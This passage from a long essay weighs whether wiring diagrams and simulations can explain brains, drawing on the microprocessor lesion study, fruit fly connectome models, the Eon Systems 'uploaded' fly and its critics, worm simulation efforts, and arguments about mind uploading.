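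The transistors do the same general kind of job, such as contributing to an adder, and a game fails if it needs that job before the first frame. The lesion result shows which transistors three particular programs need under one kind of damage, and it is false to treat it as a statement of what those transistors are for. The count of harmless transistors can also mislead, because it would include any that matter only later in the game or only when stuck off.

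Jonas and Kording do not conclude that lesions are useless. They say the experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, such as one sum. This helps explain why Chalfie's laser worked so well on the worm, where a light touch sets off one simple reaction. It is much harder to find a task that makes a large brain do only one thing.

### An exact simulation without an explanation

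The result most directly relevant to Cobb's argument is that, before any of the analyses, the chip's connectome was good enough to simulate the chip exactly. Jonas and Kording write that their study would have been impossible without it. The wiring was enough because every transistor's response to its inputs was known, so the map and one simple rule for the transistors determined what the processor would do with any given program. Neurons are far more varied, and nobody has such a rule for them.

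The experiment therefore does not support the missing-information claim, since the researchers had all the information. It does bear on the missing-theory claim, because it is close to a real version of the case Sutherland imagined. Jonas and Kording had a perfect computer simulation of the microprocessor, but their results did not explain how it worked. They already knew the explanation from other sources.

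They showed that certain analyses of complete data failed to produce a theory, but engineers provide evidence that people can get one from the same data. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on reverse engineering hardware. Much of this work starts from a netlist, a list of a chip's components and their connections, which specialists call a "sea of gates". The engineers first divide the netlist into pieces. They look for densely connected groups of components, because connections tend to be denser inside a module than between modules. They also look for near-identical strands, which probably belong to one register because the bits of one number usually pass through similar circuitry. The engineers then compare each piece with a library of known circuits, or look for distinctive features such as the chain of carries in an adder. If they guess that a piece is an adder,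 they can prove it by checking mathematically that it gives the right answer for every input. They can identify registers that hold the machine's current state because these feed back into their own inputs.

Software now does much of this. *ReVEAL* (2025) mentions several machine-learning tools that identify adders, and *RELIC-GNN* (2025) presents one that finds state registers among millions of gates. The later stages are less advanced. Karadağ and colleagues say automating the whole process "remains elusive" and that experts still have to work out by hand what the recovered algorithm is for. Most of the methods also assume an error-free netlist. The reviewers could reproduce the main results from only seven of the 30 sets of published tools and data.

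The wiring of a chip can reveal much of its organisation to someone who knows what chips usually contain. Jonas and Kording note that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) draws the same lesson, that the study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs. This supports Cobb's call for theory, and it supports Marcus equally well, because his basic operations are meant to be a list of things to look for.

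### Cobb's reading of the result

Cobb accurately reports the main finding, that the methods failed to detect the hierarchy of processing in the chip. He acknowledges that simulations can be useful for testing hypotheses. However, he says the pair used "the full range" of neuroscientific techniques, whereas they describe a "naïve use of various approaches", many of them taught in graduate courses. He also says they scanned the chip, but Visual6502 did that.

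Cobb's conclusion goes further than Jonas and Kording's. He writes that even if brains were logically designed, present tools would be "completely inadequate" for explaining them, and that the field needs major theoretical breakthroughs. Jonas and Kording say that current approaches "may fall short", however much data is available. They list as remedies better theories, experiments that separate one computation from another, and analyses that search explicitly for hierarchy. Cobb calls their closing remark bleak, but in it they say that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor and that the fault lies with current approaches. That is a reason to change the methods and try again, and they recommend using the chip to test new ones.

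The experiment also does not settle the dispute between Marcus and Crick. Crick thought the brain might have no overall logic to find. The chip has one, and the methods failed anyway, so an orderly design does not guarantee that these methods will succeed. The experiment leaves open whether the brain has such a design and whether better methods would reveal it.

### From the chip to the brain

Jonas and Kording advise scepticism about generalising from processors to brains. Neurons are slower than transistors, work in parallel on a much larger scale, and typically have several orders of magnitude more inputs. The brain also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. But Jonas and Kording argue that most differences should make the chip easier to understand. It is small, it has one type of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and an experimenter can reach every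 part of it. They see little reason to trust the methods on a brain if those methods fail on the chip.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because a method can suit a complicated system better than a simple one. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, compares the chip with the brain of a larval zebrafish. Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues projected moving stripes beneath the fish, so that it swam as if to hold its place in a stream, and then destroyed small groups of neurons whose activity had followed the stimulus or the swimming. Some fish then swam less vigorously, and after damage to an area thought to be important for swimming, the animals swam more often. Benster suggests that lesions may reveal more in a brain than in a chip, where a game usually either starts or crashes. But the extra swimming shows that lesions are hard to interpret in the fish too.

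Using games as behaviours raises a different problem. A processor runs a program from a cartridge, and its wiring is the same whichever game is running. Most of what makes Donkey Kong different from Pitfall is in the cartridge. Cobb insists in the same essay that brains have no such division between software and hardware. If he is right, failing to find the cause of a particular game in the processor's wiring is little evidence about whether the cause of a particular behaviour can be found in an animal's wiring. This problem doesn't apply to the failure to recover registers and adders, which are in the wiring.

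The main published objection is that the study included no real behaviour. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, published a month after the chip study, Krakauer, Ghazanfar, Gomez-Marin and colleagues dismiss the ten seconds without a player as a fragment of activity. They add that even recordings of a whole game, analysed with better algorithms, would not help unless the researcher had a hypothesis about the task. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would start with the game, working out what moves on the screen, what earns points and how the figures respond to the joystick. She would then ask how the chip produces all this.

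Their best example is the barn owl, which can locate a sound in the dark using the tiny difference between the times it reaches each ear. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a mechanism in which signals from the ears travel along delay lines to cells that respond only when both signals arrive together. Which cell responds indicates the sound's direction. Researchers later found a circuit of this kind in the owl, largely because they knew what to look for. But gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm. Knowing a stock of designs is as useful in biology as in electronics, with the added risk that the animal may use a different design from the one researchers know.

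Krakauer and colleagues are right about the owl, but their advice fits the chip less well. A careful study of Donkey Kong would mainly uncover the game's rules, which are in the program. A researcher might infer from those rules that the chip needs memory and arithmetic, but the instruction cycle would be harder to infer because it is the same for every game. To find it, a researcher would do better to compare many programs or run very simple ones.

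Benster proposes stimulating the circuit, starting with single components and working up to larger units. Neuroscientists can already activate small groups of cells, but Jonas and Kording did not try the equivalent on the chip. An experimenter could set the voltages on one transistor and learn how it works, then do the same with a handful and discover logic gates, then move on to an adder. This could well succeed. An adder for two eight-bit numbers and a carry has 17 inputs, so there are 2¹⁷ = 131,072 combinations, which a simulation could easily test. The difficulty is knowing which transistors to treat as a unit. A chip's connectome would help with that, but as Benster says, nobody knows whether the brain divides into modules at all.

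A later study, *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits*, applies engineering methods to a real nervous system, the fruit fly's compass circuit, which has fewer than a hundred neurons. The study simplified the wiring to its effective structure, then used a computer to search for synaptic strengths that would make it work as a ring attractor, a ring of cells that can hold one patch of activity at any position. The reconstructed circuit mimicked the dynamics of the real one. This is more than the chip study achieved, and it shows that reverse engineering can work on a product of evolution. But here too the theory came first, because the search was for strengths that would produce a ring attractor.

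## Simulating brains from their maps, and the prospect of copying a mind

When Cobb finished *The Idea of the Brain* in 2019, nobody had a complete wiring diagram of the brain of any adult animal with legs. Researchers now have several, all of the fruit fly. FlyWire, a consortium led from Princeton, mapped one adult female's brain, which has nearly 140,000 neurons and more than 54.5 million synapses, according to Scientific American's *Largest Brain Map Ever Reveals Fruit Fly’s Neurons in Exquisite Detail* (2024). In September 2026 an international team published a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the human work at 44 years. The map includes the intact neck connecting the brain and cord, so researchers can trace connections from the eyes to the legs.

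The FlyWire map shows chemical synapses but neither the electrical connections between neurons nor the chemicals that act outside synapses. It also describes only one fly, whose mushroom body had almost twice as many neurons as that of an earlier, partly mapped fly, perhaps because the earlier fly starved while growing. Cobb had said that wiring diagrams would leave out this kind of information. Models built from the map test how much the omissions matter.

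### A whole brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the female map into a simulation of 127,400 neurons. They gave every neuron the same simple rule, which modellers call "leaky integrate-and-fire":

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20
dg/dt = −g / 5

Here v is the neuron's voltage in millivolts, g is its combined input from other neurons, and t is time in milliseconds. Without input, the voltage drifts back to −52. When a neuron fires, it changes g in each cell it connects to by 0.275 per synapse, raising it if the synapses excite and lowering it if they inhibit. A cell whose voltage reaches −45 fires and resets. By these equations, a single pulse can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least about 160 synapses, so most neurons need pulses from several partners at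 nearly the same time.

The map supplied the number of synapses. Software predicted from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and therefore whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. The electrical constants came from earlier work on flies, and the only number left to adjust was the 0.275.

The team stimulated the model's sugar-tasting neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. MN9 fired in every run. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in one run out of 100. The result therefore depends on the fly's particular wiring, not just on the network's size and its mix of strong and weak connections.

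Shiu and colleagues also used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 of them would make the proboscis extend, and 10 did. Of the 95 that it predicted would have no effect, four had one. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but only 14 types had any effect, so guessing "no effect" every time would have scored 87%. The model was right in 84% of its predictions outside this experiment, and in 91% of all 164 predictions.

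Some of the successful predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to weak salt. The model predicted that they would suppress feeding, though not when the sugar was strong, and experiments confirmed both predictions. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a cell that sets off grooming, one group through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 would excite the cell strongly, and recordings confirmed this. When three inhibitory neurons were silenced in the model, the other group excited the cell too. This may explain why that group normally fails to do so, but the team had not tested the explanation in a fly.

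The model's failures show some of what it leaves out. A type of neuron called Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. In the model, every neuron is silent until stimulated, so Phantom has nothing to inhibit. The model also failed to predict that another type, Usnea, is necessary for feeding. When the researchers disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, flies behaved as if the cell were silent. Usnea therefore probably works through neuropeptides, which the map does not show.

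Both failures support the missing-information claim. But the successes count against Cobb's broader conclusion that a wiring diagram alone will explain almost no part of behaviour. The diagram, the predicted chemicals and one adjustable number were enough to predict which neurons start a meal. These are favourable cases, with short and well-studied routes from sensation to movement, and the model does not represent whether the fly is hungry or fed. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes such a simulation as "a twin of the wiring" in a single state, rather than a twin of the neuromodulated, plastic living brain.

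### A visual system trained to detect motion

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues in Turaga's group modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the circuits that detect motion. They pieced the wiring together from partial maps of the optic lobe and repeated the pattern across 721 columns, since the fly's eye is a regular grid. They did not know how quickly each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, or the strength of a single synapse between any two types. That left 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million without the map.

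The team fed the network video clips and used deep learning to adjust the 734 numbers until a small second network could determine the direction of movement from the neurons' activity. The second network received the activity from only one instant at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings from living neurons. The team trained 50 versions and compared the predictions of the best ten with 26 earlier studies.

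Some visual neurons respond to brightening and others to darkening, and the models' median prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference was known. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5, the fly's best-known motion detectors. When the researchers replaced the trained parameters with random ones, models with the real wiring still predicted the preferences for light and dark, but they predicted preferences for direction of motion poorly. Models trained with only a coarse map of which cell types connect also predicted poorly. The team needed the detailed wiring and also a correct idea of what the circuit is for, which the map did not supply. This supports the advice of Krakauer and colleagues to start from the task.

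Even so, the 50 models did not all work the same way. In a living fly, the T4c neuron prefers upward motion. Some models reproduced this preference, some had T4c prefer downward motion, and some gave it no preference. Their average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so task performance barely distinguished the models with the correct preference from the others. The upward and downward models differed in two cell types that feed into T4c. Recording T4c in a real fly is enough to choose between the groups of models, and therefore to determine what those two cell types do.

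Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the general problem by training one artificial network to imitate another that had the same wiring but different cell properties. They found that wiring alone often leaves many possible patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of neurons can narrow them to one, as *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks* also reports in its survey of such models. The two mutually inhibiting neurons from the start of the argument show why. Suppose the wiring and the input *I* are known, but the strength of the inhibition, *w*, is not. If one cell fires at rate *I*, the other must be silent, and if it fires at a rate between *I*/2 and *I*, both cells are firing equally. Recording one cell is therefore enough to predict the other's activity, even though in the first case *w* could be any number above 1.

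This means researchers may be able to predict activity without measuring every property of every cell. But matching activity doesn't show that a copy is exact, because two circuits may match in every recording so far and still respond differently to a new situation, as Marder's lobster models did.

Some theorists work from the wiring without simulating it. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) analysed the fly's optic lobe and predicted that six cell types help the fly to see shapes and respond to the orientation of what it sees. Lichtman recommends this order of work, with the map first and the hypothesis second. If recordings confirm these predictions, the study would be a strong reply to Cobb.

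### A fly in a simulated body

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, seemingly confirmed a couple of days later that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The announcement, which appears in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gave the underlying brain model's accuracy as 95%. Shiu, who now works at Eon, developed that model, and 95% is its score in the light-activation experiment alone.

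Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more modest claims. It describes a system that combines Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model and an existing simulation of the fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model responds, and a few of its output neurons control the body. One pair controls turning, another type controls forward speed, and MN9 controls feeding, though a real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands from the brain to the body. Eon chose by hand how strongly each output affects movement, and the leg movements come from a separate controller trained to imitate real flies. Eon calls the visual model "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affects what the virtual fly does. The company also warns that the demonstration does not prove that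 structure alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour.

Outside researchers objected mainly to the word "uploaded". Turaga said in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that any random network might produce a walking fly if someone connected it to this body in the same way. Shiu conceded that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it an embodied model. Even Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and takes uploading seriously, says in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

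Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) made the most vivid criticism with another simulation. In *The digital sphinx*, they put a simulated worm brain into a simulated fly body. They fed signals from the body's 148 sensors at random into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The trained network had done all the learning, so the creature walked very realistically even though worms have no legs and the activity of its simulated neurons was meaningless.

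Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's. The reviewers of *The digital sphinx* replied that the team should have tested this. One also pointed out that worm circuits can produce rhythms, which are useful for walking, so the wiring may have contributed something. Shuffling the wiring is a good way to check whether it matters. Shiu and colleagues had done this for feeding, and their model failed when the wiring was wrong. Their work therefore provides evidence for how taste leads to eating in Eon's fly, but the fly's lifelike walk is very weak evidence about its brain.

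### The worm

People have been trying to simulate the worm for longer, and with less success. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* lists projects at the University of Oregon, Sony and Hiroshima University between about 1997 and 2004, and concludes that everyone who has tried to build the worm has failed. OpenWorm, the best-known attempt, grew out of a New Year's resolution that the software engineer Giovanni Idili posted online on 1 January 2010. In 2024 a Beijing group published a model that combined the worm's brain, body and surroundings. Brunton's team followed that model in setting the strengths of the sphinx's synapses.

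The worm's 302 neurons have been harder to simulate than the fly's 127,400, partly because the worm projects aimed at a whole animal, whereas Shiu's team tested a few of the fly's circuits. The worm may also be harder to simulate from a map. Shiu and colleagues cite the worm signalling atlas, in which synapse counts predicted activity poorly, as a warning that their own method will fail wherever much of the signalling happens outside synapses.

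Gal Haspel, Konrad Kording and others have proposed getting the missing information by experiment. Researchers would use light to activate neurons, one at a time and in groups, record how the rest of the nervous system responds, and repeat this until they could work out what each cell does with its inputs. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* explains that a worm suits this work because researchers can't cut a living brain into pieces and study them in parallel, so they need a single small animal in which light can reach every neuron. According to Discover's *We're This Close To Reverse Engineering A Nervous System*, the group hopes to find a way to translate between annotated connectomes and function that would help with larger brains.

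This largely answers the missing-information claim. It is also a sensible response from Kording to his own chip study, in which he and Jonas had mostly observed a running program or disabled one transistor at a time. But someone with a table of what every neuron does to every other could still be in the same position as Sutherland's opponent, with an excellent simulation and no short account of how it works.

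### Cobb's case against uploading

Mind uploading means copying a particular person's mind into a computer. In the Guardian essay, Cobb calls the usual version of the idea "wrong, or at best hopelessly naive". He argues that a brain has no distinct software but is "wetware", in which what happens cannot be separated from where it happens. He says that imagining the mind moving to a server treats it as something that floats about in the brain, an idea he traces to Descartes. He also objects that, in practice, researchers would need a precise simulation of the brain, enormous computing power, and an understanding of neurons far beyond today's. They would first have to model fully "a nervous system capable of holding a single state, never mind a thought".

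Cobb's point that the brain has no line between software and hardware is effective against anyone who wants to extract a mind and leave the brain behind. Advocates of brain emulation instead want to simulate the neurons and their connections, so as to reproduce whatever depends on the physical organisation. Cobb has little ground to call this impossible, because he says in the same essay that if mind is a product of matter, people should in principle be able to mimic it in a device. A simulated brain might still lack consciousness, or be a different person from the original, but his point about software doesn't establish either.

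His practical objection is stronger, though part of it is out of date. The fly's compass circuit holds a state, the direction the animal is facing, and Shiu and colleagues note that a model much like theirs reproduced how it does this. That result covers only one circuit, not a whole nervous system. Eon did not show that its fly had anything similar, and *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* lists the compass signal among the evidence a real upload should provide.

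Advocates of brain simulation agree with Cobb that copying a human mind is a long way off. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* treats a near-perfect human simulation as a distant goal and acknowledges more than 25 years of failure with the worm, but argues that the tools to simulate the worm now exist. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports on a study of progress in the worm, the zebrafish larva, the fly, the mouse and the human. Anton Arkhipov, one of its authors, says that understanding of gene expression and electrical properties in single cells has improved by orders of magnitude in two decades. Supercomputers can already run simplified models on the scale of a mammal's brain. Cobb therefore seems to have overstated the obstacle posed by computing power and understated the one posed by the shortage of measurements.

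### Does a copy require understanding?

Cobb says that uploading would require an understanding of how neurons function. This is right if he means a reliable rule for what each neuron does with its inputs, but it doesn't mean that anyone would need a theory of the whole network. The simulator of the 6502 chip ran Donkey Kong from a map of the chip and a rule for transistors, without a description of an adder. If researchers had equally good information about a brain, they could in principle copy it without knowing how it thinks. The lack of such information is therefore a direct objection to uploading in a way that the lack of a theory isn't.

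In practice, some theory would probably be necessary anyway, because nobody can measure everything. Bing Brunton, who was once sceptical of connectomes and now thinks they are useful, told Carroll on Mindscape that an engineer can design a roof without solving the quantum mechanics of its beams. A modeller of the brain can likewise ignore many details of its cells, but Brunton says she does not know which details are crucial. A theory of what the network does would help her choose. It would also help check the copy, since the sphinx shows that convincing behaviour isn't enough.

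Copying a particular person's mind presents a further difficulty. Lappalainen's method finds values that make a network good at detecting motion, but many sets of values do this about equally well. The method therefore produces a plausible model of a fly without recovering the values in the particular fly whose brain was imaged, and uploading would require those values. A person's memories presumably depend on details that differ from everyone else's, and training a network on a general task would not reveal them. Carboncopies wants the field to agree on success criteria for each goal of brain emulation. For a human upload, those criteria would have to cover the individual as well as the species.

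### Artificial networks as a test case

Large language models come close to the situation that Sutherland imagined. Their developers can read the strength of every connection, record every unit, change any of them and run the same input again. Yet Cobb told Eagleman in August 2025 that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of such networks, would answer "I don't know" if asked how they work. Full access had evidently not been enough to produce a general explanation, which is better evidence for the claim that a theory is missing than anything from the worm or the maggot.

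Cobb doubts that these networks can serve as models of the brain until people know how they work. He recalled a related complaint that Crick made in the 1980s. Networks then learned by backpropagation, in which error signals travel backwards through the same connections, and Crick objected that brains don't work like that. His complaint largely doesn't apply to Lappalainen's model, which uses backpropagation only to find the unknown numbers, and whose units each stand for a real neuron with the connections that the map shows.

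It also gives some idea of what could happen if researchers hand their connectomes to AI, as Cobb suggests. Deep learning produced the settings without an explanation, and Lappalainen and colleagues then examined the trained network to see how the T4 cell detects motion. Excitation reaches the cell quickly and inhibition arrives late from one side, so excitation arrives first when something moves in the preferred direction. Experiments on living flies had already found the same mechanism.
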